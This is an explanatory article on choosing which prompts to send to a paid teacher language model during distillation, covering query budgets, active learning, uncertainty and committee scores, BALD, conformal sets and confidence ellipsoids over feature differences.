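# Choosing distillation queries by student–teacher disagreement: how it saves teacher calls and what risks it creates

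## What is distillation from a paid teacher, and why choose the prompts?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and expensive to run, while the student is usually small enough to run on a company's own machines or on a phone. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and much of its form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they trained small networks to reproduce the predictions of what they called a cumbersome model.

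Today the student and teacher are often both language models, and someone else often owns the teacher. The owner charges for each call and may cap the number of calls per day. Whoever trains the student therefore has a query budget, the number of teacher calls they can afford or are allowed. Query selection means choosing which prompts to send to the teacher within that budget. One natural idea is to choose prompts on which the student and teacher would disagree, because the student learns little from a prompt that both models answer alike.

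A single step of training shows why. The trainer sends a prompt to the teacher, the teacher returns an answer, and the trainer adjusts the student so that this answer becomes more probable. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token it knows. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the usual training loss is

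$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A token to which the student already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum. A token to which it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. As Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company of that name, puts the same point, the student moves toward each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to write that token itself. An answer the student would have written anyway barely changes it, and costs as much as any other.

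### Labels and access

The loss above treats the teacher's answer as a hard label, counting one token at each position as right and all the others as wrong. A soft label is the teacher's whole probability distribution. The example task in *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), set at the US Federal Reserve Board, is to judge whether a news article suggests that GDP is rising, flat or falling. The hard label might be "rising". The soft label might be 0.60 for rising, 0.35 for flat and 0.05 for falling (invented figures), which also shows the student that the choice was close.

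Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made soft labels more informative with a temperature $T$. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Raising $T$ flattens the distribution, so small probabilities carry more weight in training. They trained the student on a weighted average of two losses, one against the soft labels and one against the correct answers, and multiplied the soft-label loss by $T^2$ because its gradients shrink as $1/T^2$. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that matching soft labels in this way is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical.

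A trainer can get soft labels directly only with white-box access, which shows the teacher's probabilities or internal states, while black-box access shows only the text. *SODA* (2026) describes black-box access as the practical reality for proprietary teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude, and names ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written answers as the default method in that setting. A black-box trainer can approximate a soft label by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but must pay for every repetition.

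### Who writes the text the student learns from

In fixed-data training, the trainer collects the teacher's answers once and reuses them for as many passes as needed. But the student then practises continuing the teacher's text, while in use it has to continue its own. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice will rarely reach. Song and Zheng trace the concern to an older result on imitation learning. In the worst case, an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states can lead to a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps (here $T$ is a length, not a temperature), so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the total error.

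In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer instead, and the teacher gives feedback on it. In the standard version, the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student wrote, and the trainer penalises tokens given a low probability. Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already been trained on 400,000 fixed prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy training on about 77,000 prompts, with four student attempts at each, raised its score to 70%. The company extrapolated from the fixed-data curve and estimated that training on more teacher-written answers would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, an estimate it called optimistic.

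That recipe needs token probabilities, which a black-box teacher doesn't provide. Two workarounds differ greatly in cost. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat once. They then trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly. The student writes new answers in every round, but the teacher's answers are reused, so the training loop needs no more teacher calls. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, call the teacher throughout training. For each prompt, the teacher writes four answers, compares them with eight student attempts to draw up a marking scheme, and then grades each attempt against the scheme. That makes thirteen teacher outputs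 per prompt, compared with one for plain fine-tuning. Hong, Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full training run at about 1,500 dollars.

### What the calls cost

As an invented example, suppose a trainer has 100,000 prompts, the teacher writes 1,000 tokens in reply to each, and the provider charges 10 dollars per million output tokens. The answers come to 100 million tokens and cost 1,000 dollars. If the provider allows 10,000 calls a day, collecting them takes ten days, which would bother most companies more than the cost.

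Training that needs fresh teacher output in each round multiplies both the cost and the time. Five rounds over the same prompts cost 5,000 dollars and take fifty days. The teacher's feedback can't simply be reused, because feedback on what the student wrote in round one is of little use for what it writes in round four. Longer answers raise the price but not the number of calls. At 10,000 tokens per answer, which is not unusually long for a model that reasons step by step, a single round costs 10,000 dollars and still takes ten days.

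The formal definition of a query budget counts calls. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, write $q(x_i) = 1$ if the trainer sends prompt $x_i$ to the teacher and 0 if not, and require

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i) \le B,$$

with the budget $B$ much smaller than the number of available prompts $n$. They prefer calls to tokens partly because providers limit requests, and partly because choosing $B$ items from a list is a simpler problem than packing answers of unknown length into a token allowance. Call counts also do not depend on how a given model splits text into tokens. This is reasonable, but it hides something. If a selection rule favours hard prompts, it probably favours long answers too, and then a saving of 90% in calls is a smaller saving in money. Le and colleagues also treat computation on the trainer's own machines as free by comparison, an assumption that most of the case for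 query selection shares.

### How many prompts are wasted

The best direct evidence that many teacher calls add little comes from *DeltaPrompts* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 139,000 questions about charts and documents from standard training sets and put each one to a large vision-language model and a small one, sixteen times each. Another model grouped equivalent final answers to produce an answer distribution for each model on each question. The researchers measured disagreement as the KL divergence between the two distributions, which was zero for as many as 69% of the questions.

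They then trained the student on sets of between 500 and 10,000 questions. The first 500 questions raised its average score by about one percentage point, whichever set they came from. Beyond that, questions with zero divergence added almost nothing, even at twenty times the number, while questions with some divergence kept improving the student roughly with the logarithm of their number. Divergence compares only final answers, so two models that reach the same answer by different reasoning count as agreeing. The student could therefore still learn something from zero-divergence questions, though the training results suggest not much. If the invented example has the same share of zero-divergence questions, 690 of its 1,000 dollars and nearly seven of its ten days go to prompts that soon stop helping.

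### The selection loop and its difficulty

The remedy comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the model being trained helps choose its own examples. Luccioli and colleagues apply it with a language model in place of the human annotator. The trainer starts with a large pool of unanswered prompts and gives each an acquisition score, an estimate of how useful the teacher's answer would be. The trainer then sends the highest-scoring prompts to the teacher, trains the student on the answers, and rescores the remaining pool with the updated student. This cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

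With the earlier prices, a trainer might score all 100,000 prompts locally, buy answers to the top 2,000, and repeat this five times. The answers would cost 100 dollars, and the daily limit allows buying them all in one day if the training between rounds is quick enough. The trainer scores the prompts again each round because the student changes. Once it has learned to read logarithmic axes, answers to the other prompts about them are no longer worth buying. Some methods use only one round. Le and colleagues first train a mid-sized local model without the teacher, score the pool with it, and then spend the entire budget in a single batch.

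All of this depends on the score, which is difficult to compute because disagreement compares the student's answer with the teacher's, and the trainer doesn't have the teacher's answer until after paying for it. To rank the pool by true disagreement, the trainer would have to buy an answer to every prompt, which would eliminate the savings. Jung and colleagues could measure the gap because their teacher's weights are public and no provider was charging by the call. At the invented prices, buying sixteen answers to each of 139,000 questions would cost about 22,000 dollars and take more than seven months, whereas buying one answer to each would cost 1,390 dollars and take two weeks.

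Measuring disagreement takes computing time even when the trainer owns the teacher, and it may not improve the student. *Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing prompts for on-policy distillation between two models of 1.5 billion parameters. Picking the 8 prompts with the greatest measured disagreement from a pool of 384 took an estimated 3.3 hours of GPU time, and the resulting student averaged 36.94 on four tests. Picking 8 at random took no GPU time and averaged 37.65. With 48 prompts, the screening took 16.3 hours and random choice again scored slightly higher. The margins are under one point and the disagreement method had a single run at each size, so the results show no benefit from the method but don't prove that it does harm. They also don't necessarily contradict Jung and colleagues, who discarded prompts with no gap and kept a varied set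 of the rest, a much broader selection than only the few prompts with the widest gap.

With a paid teacher, then, every method has to predict disagreement from something cheaper. The literature offers four main stand-ins:

- the student's own uncertainty about the prompt;
- disagreement among several students;
- the worst case over a confidence set, meaning the largest gap that any parameter values still plausible on the data so far would allow;
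- the gap seen on earlier calls.

Any of them can miss useful prompts. A student may be quite sure of an answer that the teacher would reject, and selecting prompts by the student's uncertainty will then skip one the trainer wanted.

A bank whose contract allows it to train on a provider's answers can run this loop, and so can someone copying the model against the provider's terms, which security researchers call model extraction. (They also call the teacher the victim and the student the surrogate.) The bank mostly cares about capability, meaning how well the student solves the bank's tasks, and would be glad if the student avoided the teacher's mistakes. A copier may care more about fidelity, meaning how closely the student matches the teacher, mistakes included. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) defines success by fidelity, specifically how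 hard it becomes, given a fixed number of queries, for a specified class of evaluators to tell the student's answers from the teacher's.

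## How can disagreement be predicted before the teacher answers?

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applications sorted by income, and the teacher approves every application above some cut-off that the bank doesn't know. The bank could send the teacher all 1,000, or it could start with the one in the middle. If the teacher approves that one, the cut-off must lie in the lower half, and the bank already knows the answer for everyone in the upper half. Each further call halves the remaining range. Ten calls are enough to find the cut-off, because it has 1,001 possible positions and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024. The bank can then infer the other 990 labels without calling the teacher.

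This is binary search, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) use in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* to show how choosing examples can reduce the number a learner needs. To place a cut-off with an expected error below $\epsilon$, a learner needs on the order of $(1/\epsilon)\ln(1/\epsilon)$ random examples, but only on the order of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ chosen ones, which is an exponential saving. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constants, that is about 6,900 random examples against 7 chosen ones.

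### Rules that still fit the answers

Binary search works because the bank keeps track of which cut-offs are still possible. The version space is the set of all rules that agree with every label so far. In the loan example, it contains every cut-off between the highest income the teacher has refused and the lowest it has approved. If every rule in the version space gives the same answer to a prompt, the bank can fill in the label itself, so a call to the teacher is useful only when at least two rules disagree.

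Cohn and colleagues call the examples on which the surviving rules differ the region of uncertainty. Their method, selective sampling, draws unlabelled examples at random and requests labels only for those inside the region. Without this filter, learning gets less and less efficient, because each useful label shrinks the region and makes a random example more likely to fall outside it.

Some prompts inside the region are better than others. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, measured the value of a question by how it divides the version space. Let $V$ be the volume of the version space, $V^+$ the part whose rules answer yes, and $V^-$ the part whose rules answer no. If every surviving rule is equally likely to be the teacher's, the expected information from the answer is

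$$I = -\frac{V^+}{V}\log_2\frac{V^+}{V} - \frac{V^-}{V}\log_2\frac{V^-}{V},$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two parts are equal. A question that splits the rules 99 to 1 yields only 0.08 bits on average, because the likely answer eliminates almost nothing.

Nobody can compute these volumes for a complex model, so Seung and colleagues estimate the split with a committee of students. They train an even number of students on the same labels, drawing each at random from the version space, and look for an input on which half answer yes and half answer no. They send that input to the teacher, add the answer to the training set, retrain the committee and repeat. A larger committee brings each query closer to halving the version space exactly. In the two simple models they analysed, a guessing game with a cut-off and a single-layer network, the error fell exponentially with the number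 of queries, whereas with random examples it fell only in inverse proportion to their number.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that a committee of two is enough for the error to fall exponentially with the number of queries, as long as the expected information per query stays above some fixed positive amount. As the error falls, the committee has to search through more unlabelled inputs to find one it disagrees on. The number grows roughly as the inverse of the error, so at an error of 1% it takes on the order of 100 tries. The extra searching is worthwhile for a trainer who runs the students locally and pays only for the teacher.

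### When the exponential saving disappears

The loan example is unusually kind. Once the bank has narrowed the cut-off down, the surviving rules differ only on a thin strip of applications. Other problems leave rules that are all nearly right and still differ almost everywhere. The disagreement coefficient measures how bad this gets. Let $f$ be the true rule, $B(f,r)$ the set of rules that differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs, and $\mathrm{DIS}$ the inputs on which at least two rules in a set differ. Then

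$$\theta_f(\epsilon) = \sup_{r > \epsilon} \frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(f,r))\big)}{r},$$

with a minimum value of 1. *Activized Learning*, a theoretical study of turning ordinary learning methods into active ones, shows that selective sampling needs on the order of $\theta_f(\epsilon)\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ labels for any class of rules of finite complexity (in the technical sense of finite VC dimension). If $\theta$ stays constant as $\epsilon$ shrinks, the exponential saving survives. If $\theta$ grows like $1/\epsilon$, it is gone.

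For a cut-off, a rule within $r$ of the truth places the cut-off at most $r$ to either side. These rules differ only on a strip of width $2r$, so $\theta = 2$. If the teacher instead approves only applications between a lower and an upper limit, and inputs are spread uniformly, *Activized Learning* (2011) gives $\theta = \max(1/w, 4)$, where $w$ is the fraction of inputs in that band. A band that covers 1% of the pool has a coefficient of 100. Until a label lands inside it, the band could be anywhere, and random search takes about 100 labels on average to hit it. After that, two binary searches find the limits quickly. If the band has no width, $\theta = 1/\epsilon$, and the learner ends up querying every input.

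Distillation has many such bands. For example, a teacher and student may agree on nearly all banking questions but disagree on one rare kind of contract. No search method can find that disagreement until a teacher call happens to include such a contract.

High dimensions and label noise also reduce the saving. For flat boundaries through the origin in $k$ dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) puts the disagreement coefficient within a factor of 4 of $\pi\sqrt{k}$, as long as $\pi\sqrt{k}$ is below $1/r$. At 4,096 dimensions, $\pi\sqrt{k}$ is about 200. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) reports that theory allows at best a constant-factor saving when labels are very noisy, but an exponential saving when noise is low. A teacher language model that samples its words can give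 different answers to the same prompt, which acts as label noise for the student.

The pool matters too, because a trainer can only ask the teacher about prompts in the pool. Sharma (2026) proved in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* that, for flat boundaries through the origin, choosing from a pool can need nearly as few labels as writing one's own queries. For every direction, the pool must contain inputs in that direction or the opposite one, and the inputs must not concentrate on any single hyperplane. If either condition fails, some cases need on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels even with an unlimited pool, compared with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for a learner that can write its own inputs.

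Cohn and colleagues recognized early on that this approach is limited for large networks. A network with many hidden units can fit the same labels in so many ways that the region of uncertainty covers almost the whole input space until the network has learned the task well, and by then selection is no longer needed. Their most practical test was predicting whether an electrical power system was running securely. Networks trained on 2,500 random examples had an error of 4.82%. When selective sampling chose 2,000 of the 2,500 examples, the error fell to 4.21%, a real gain but far from exponential. Language models are far larger than any network of 1994, and although the theory gives a reason to choose prompts for them, it doesn't predict how many teacher calls this will save. Practitioners therefore rank prompts by scores that are easy to compute.

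### Scores from one student

The simplest scores need only the student's probabilities. Let $p_1, p_2, \dots$ be the probabilities the student gives to the possible labels for a prompt, with $p_{(1)}$ the largest and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. The three standard scores are

$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - p_{(1)},$$

$$\text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)},$$

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

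A high least-confidence score or high entropy marks an uncertain prompt. A small margin also indicates uncertainty, so when using margin, the trainer picks the prompts where it is smallest.

The scores can rank the same prompts differently. Take the earlier task of judging whether a news article suggests that GDP is rising, flat or falling, and suppose the student gives these (invented) probabilities to two articles:

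| | Rising, flat, falling | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Article B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.57 |

Margin picks article A, where the student's top two labels are equally probable, while least confidence and entropy pick article B, where no label has a probability near zero.

Each score predicts something different about the teacher's answer. Suppose the teacher chooses among the labels with the same probabilities the student gives them. Least confidence is then the chance that the teacher's label differs from the student's top label, which is 50% for article A and 60% for article B. Entropy is the expected training loss on the teacher's label, measured in bits. Margin measures how close the student is to switching its top label, which matters most if the trainer only cares about which label ranks first.

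Margin has a good record in experiments. *Cache & Distil* (Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) tested such scores on four classification tasks with a paid language model as the teacher, and margin and query by committee gave the most consistent benefit. (The paper calculates margin by subtracting log-probabilities, which ranks articles A and B the same way.) Entropy can do worse than random selection. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (Nguyen, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. By the fourth round of labelling, the student had reached 82.6% accuracy with margin, 78.7% with random selection and only 67.0% with entropy. A likely reason is that with 100 classes, entropy can be high because the student spreads a little probability over dozens of them, which is weak evidence about the two or three it might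 really confuse.

All three scores miss prompts on which the student is confidently wrong. Cohn and colleagues illustrated this failure with a network trained to learn a shape made of two separate triangles. The first random sample happened to include no points from the right triangle, so the network confidently classified the whole right side as empty. They then repeatedly requested labels for points where the network's output lay between 0.1 and 0.9. After ten rounds, the network had refined the left triangle but still missed the right one entirely.

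### Scores from several students

To fix this, they trained two networks on the same labels. One labelled as little of the space positive as possible, and the other as much as possible. Both fitted the data but differed over the unexplored right side, so the next queries went there. A second student can reveal where a single student is wrongly confident, but only if something makes the two differ there.

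With a paid teacher, Ramírez and colleagues build a committee from versions of the student saved during earlier rounds of training. If $\hat y$ is the current student's answer and $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_d$ are the answers of $d$ earlier versions, the score is the share that contradict it:

$$\text{committee disagreement} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_j \neq \hat y].$$

They use $d = 4$. The committee is easy to assemble, but its members were trained on overlapping data and may well make the same mistakes.

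Counting votes also discards each member's confidence. Suppose two students answer two yes-or-no questions. On the first, one student gives yes a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. On the second, they give it 0.51 and 0.49. Both times the vote splits one to one and the average probability of yes is 0.5, so neither a vote count nor the entropy of the average can distinguish the two questions. But they call for different decisions about whether to query the teacher. On the first, at least one student has learned something wrong, and the teacher's answer will show which. The second may be a close call for the teacher too, in which case a single answer would settle little.

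Mutual information separates the two cases. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced it for this purpose under the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. With $\theta$ now standing for a student's parameters and $D$ for the data so far, the score is

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big].$$

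Here $H$ is entropy. The first term is the entropy of the students' average prediction, and the second is the average of their individual entropies. For the students at 0.99 and 0.01, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each individual prediction has 0.08 bits, so the score is 0.92. For the students at 0.51 and 0.49, both terms are almost exactly 1 bit and the score is 0.0003. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used BALD to choose which galaxy images volunteers should classify, describes the high-scoring case as "confident disagreement between possible models".

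BALD is closely related to query by committee. In the setting of Seung and colleagues, every student gives a definite yes or no, so BALD's second term, the average uncertainty of the individual students, is zero, and its first term equals the information gained by splitting the version space. Subtracting the second term changes the score only when individual students can be unsure.

The formula assumes that the trainer can draw students from all those plausible on the data, weighted by how plausible they are. This is infeasible for a large network, so people use approximations. One of the most common is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network at each prediction, so that repeated predictions resemble those of slightly different students. *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies BALD to a model that outlines objects in images and has hundreds of millions of parameters. It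 freezes the model and estimates uncertainty only for the last layer of a small network added on top. The score therefore includes only the uncertainty that this layer can represent, and can miss confident errors in the frozen part.

Even an exact BALD score may favour the wrong queries. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that BALD rewards learning about the parameters, whether or not they affect the predictions anyone needs. If a bank's prompt pool happens to include poetry, the students may disagree confidently about metre, and the bank will use teacher calls on those prompts because BALD doesn't account for where the student will be used.

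### Keeping a batch from filling with near-duplicates

All these scores are computed for one prompt at a time, but trainers request answers in batches because retraining after every call would take too long. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that applications of BALD usually take the $b$ highest-scoring items, which amounts to adding up their individual scores. That sum can greatly overstate how much the batch teaches the student. If the pool holds fifty rewordings of one question about a logarithmic axis, and the student is unsure about it, all fifty get high scores, even though the first answer would probably teach the student most of what the other forty-nine would.

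*BatchBALD* replaces the sum with the information that all the answers in the batch would give together. If the batch contains two copies of the prompt from the earlier example, where the two students are at 0.99 and 0.01, adding the scores gives 1.84 bits. The joint information is only 0.98 bits, so the second copy adds 0.06. It couldn't add much more, because telling two equally likely students apart takes exactly 1 bit.

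Other rules use similarity between prompts. The trainer turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar content lie close together, and then avoids choosing neighbours. In the version that Ramírez and colleagues tested, called Coreset, a prompt goes to the teacher only if its similarity to the closest prompt already sent is below a threshold. Coreset was the weakest of their methods. That isn't surprising, because the student can answer a prompt well even when it is unlike all the others.

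Combining the two ideas works better. Nguyen and colleagues first keep twenty times as many top-scoring images as they can afford to label. From these they choose the batch $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \delta(u) \max_{s \in S} k(u, s),$$

where $U$ is the unlabelled pool, $\delta(u)$ is the uncertainty score of image $u$, and $k(u,s)$ is the similarity between two images. Every image in the pool counts towards the total according to its score and its similarity to the nearest chosen image. Once the batch contains one image of a certain kind, a second adds almost nothing, because the maximum is already high. When they dropped this step on CIFAR-100 and simply took the top scorers, the average height of the learning curve fell from 0.859 to 0.809, and final accuracy from 91.5% to 89.6%. The diversity rule added less than a tenth of a second per round.

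### Sets of plausible labels

The scores so far rely on the student's probabilities, which are often too confident. Conformal prediction can correct for this without changing the student. It replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

In distillation, the right label is the one the teacher would give. A trainer could first send a few hundred randomly chosen prompts to the teacher and keep the answers out of training. For each prompt, the trainer computes $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's answer. This value is large when that probability is low. To get 90% coverage, the trainer finds the threshold $q$ that 90% of these values fall below, with a small correction for sample size. The conformal set for a new prompt then contains every label $c$ with $-\log p(c) \le q$.

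Suppose the probability threshold is 0.08. Article A then gets the set {rising, flat}, and article B gets all three labels. An article to which the student gives 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 gets only {rising}. For new prompts drawn in the same way as the calibration prompts, the sets will contain the teacher's answer at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the student's probabilities are poor, but the sets will then be larger.

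However, the guarantee holds only on average across prompts, so coverage could be 98% on common questions and 50% on a rare kind. A set with one label therefore doesn't prove that the teacher would agree on that particular prompt. The guarantee also stops applying once the trainer selects prompts for difficulty, because the selected batch no longer resembles the random calibration sample. Calibration also uses part of the query budget.

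Nguyen and colleagues build one set of labels for the student and another for the teacher, and compare the two. Their teacher is CLIP, a public model that matches images with text descriptions, and their student is a small classifier on top of a separate vision model. They choose the thresholds so that the teacher's sets hold three labels on average and the student's five. Because they choose the thresholds by set size rather than coverage, the usual guarantee of a chosen coverage level doesn't apply. The coverage they measured was typically 90–95% for the teacher and 85–90% for the student.

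For each image they take every label that appears in either set, drop the others, and rescale both models' probabilities to sum to 1. They measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them. The final score mixes this gap with the student's own entropy:

$$\delta(x) = w\,\mathrm{JS}(p_S, p_T) + (1-w)\,H(p_S), \qquad w = \frac{\max p_T}{\max p_T + \max p_S}.$$

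Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. If the teacher's top probability is 0.9 and the student's is 0.45, the gap gets two thirds of the weight. As the student's confidence rises over the rounds, the weight shifts towards the student's entropy.

After twenty rounds on CIFAR-100, the method reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the best of the ten alternatives. It helped most where the student and teacher kept disagreeing for many rounds. On two easier image datasets, Caltech101 and Caltech256, the student soon agreed with the teacher, and the advantage faded.

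The paid labels in this experiment are the datasets' correct classes, which stand in for a human annotator's labels. The teacher, CLIP, runs locally on every image before selection starts, and its outputs only help decide which images the annotator should label. Someone distilling from a paid model can't copy the method directly, because the score needs the teacher's probabilities for every candidate. They could build only the student's sets, or replace CLIP with a free model and hope that it disagrees with the student on the same inputs as the paid model.

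### When the answer is a long text

Everything above assumes a short list of possible labels. Ramírez and colleagues restrict their study to classification for this reason, and because free text is hard to evaluate automatically. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. No student can list the probabilities of them all, so the formulas for margin, entropy and conformal sets can't practically be applied to whole answers.

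The probability of the student's whole answer mostly measures length, so it is a poor substitute for disagreement. If the student gives each token it writes a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36 and a 200-token answer has one of 0.00004, although the student is equally confident in each token. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but can hide uncertainty about an important word. Suppose the meaning of a 200-token report depends on one word, and the student gives equal probability to "rise" and "fall". That 1 bit of uncertainty adds only 0.005 bits per token to the average, which is hard to distinguish from harmless uncertainty about phrasing.

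Differences in wording can also inflate a committee's disagreement. If the trainer compares text, two students that write "GDP is rising" and "the economy is growing" count as disagreeing, though they mean the same thing. A better approach is to have the student answer each prompt several times, group the answers by meaning, and treat the groups as labels. Suppose the student answers two prompts eight times each and words every answer differently. Compared as text, the answers to each prompt have an entropy of 3 bits, the maximum for eight answers. If four answers to the first prompt mean "rising" and four mean "flat", grouping lowers the entropy to 1 bit. If all eight answers to the second mean "rising", the entropy falls to zero and the trainer can skip that prompt. Jung and colleagues grouped final answers this way to measure disagreement between two models. Applied to the student alone,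 the method needs no teacher calls, only more local computing.

Answers are easy to group when they end in a number or a verdict. Legal summaries and advice are much harder to group, because two answers may reach the same conclusion but differ in a caveat. Someone then has to decide which differences count, and the score depends on that decision. An alternative is to represent each answer as a vector of features and measure the distance between vectors, which makes disagreement a matter of degree rather than yes or no.

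## How do confidence sets over feature differences pick the next prompt?

When a language model reads a prompt $x$ followed by an answer $y$, its last internal layer holds a few thousand numbers that summarise the pair. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for this vector. The feature difference for a prompt is the teacher's vector minus the student's:

$$z = \phi(x, y_{\text{teacher}}) - \phi(x, y_{\text{student}}).$$

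With good features, two answers that mean the same thing give a $z$ near zero even if they share no wording. When $z$ is large, its direction shows how the answers differ, which a single uncertainty score can't show. If the trainer has already collected a hundred teacher answers that differ from the student's in one direction, the next prompt should probably be one where the answers differ in another direction.

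Researchers developed the mathematics for a related problem, in which a person marks the better of two answers and the aim is to collect as few of these judgements as possible. The mathematics also applies to distillation, but with one serious gap, because $z$ depends on the teacher's unseen answer.

### From comparisons to plausible weights

Some differences between answers matter more than others. The simplest way to express this is a reward that is linear in the features,

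$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where $\theta$ is a list of weights, one per feature. (The letter stood for a student's parameters earlier; here it stands only for these weights.) The teacher's answer then beats the student's by a reward gap of $\theta^\top z$. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, suggest building $\phi$ by removing the last layer of a pre-trained language model, so that $\theta$ takes the place of that layer's weights. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on such judgements.

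Real features have no names, but suppose a bank's model had only two: how detailed an answer is and how legally cautious it is. If the teacher's answer is one unit more detailed than the student's and equally cautious, $z = (1,0)$. If it is one unit more cautious and equally detailed, $z = (0,1)$. With weights $\theta = (0.5, 2)$, the extra detail is worth 0.5 and the extra caution 2.

The trainer has to infer the weights from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model links the two by making a judge prefer the teacher's answer with probability

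$$P(\text{teacher preferred}) = \sigma(\theta^\top z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\top z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Let $o_s = 1$ if the judge preferred the teacher's answer in comparison $s$, and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of all the judgements is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_s \Big[ o_s \log \sigma(\theta^\top z_s) + (1-o_s)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_s)\big)\Big],$$

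and the estimate $\hat\theta$ is the set of weights that makes it largest.

Many other weights fit the judgements almost as well. A hundred comparisons between answers that differ only in detail pin down the weight on detail and leave the weight on caution open. The matrix

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top$$

keeps the count. For any direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top V u$ equals $\lambda$ plus the sum of $(u^\top z_s)^2$, which is the amount of evidence collected in that direction. The small constant $\lambda$ makes $V$ invertible before there is any data. The confidence set is then

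$$\mathcal{C} = \big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V (\theta-\hat\theta) \le \beta^2 \big\}.$$

The confidence set is an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ that is narrower in directions with more evidence. It serves the same purpose as the version space, but with some slack because judges make mistakes. The radius $\beta$ determines the slack, and in the theory it is set so that the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid with high probability. In the analysis by Das and colleagues, $\beta$ grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

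The curvature of the log-likelihood around its peak determines the ellipsoid's shape. In the exact matrix, each term $z_s z_s^\top$ is multiplied by $\sigma'(\hat\theta^\top z_s)$, the slope of the curve at the estimated gap. This factor falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.045 at a gap of 3, because a judgement provides little information when its result was nearly certain beforehand. Das and colleagues use the exact matrix in their theory and the simpler $V$ in their practical method, because updating $V$ takes less computation.

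### The width of a prompt

How far could the true reward gap on a prompt lie from the estimate? For any plausible $\theta$, the error is $z^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)$. Inserting $V^{-1/2}V^{1/2}$, which changes nothing, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|z^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)| = \big|(V^{-1/2}z)^\top\, V^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\big| \le \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}\;\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V(\theta-\hat\theta)} \le \beta\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}.$$

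The last step uses the definition of the confidence set. No smaller bound holds, because one point on the surface of the ellipsoid reaches it exactly. The width of the prompt is $w = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$.

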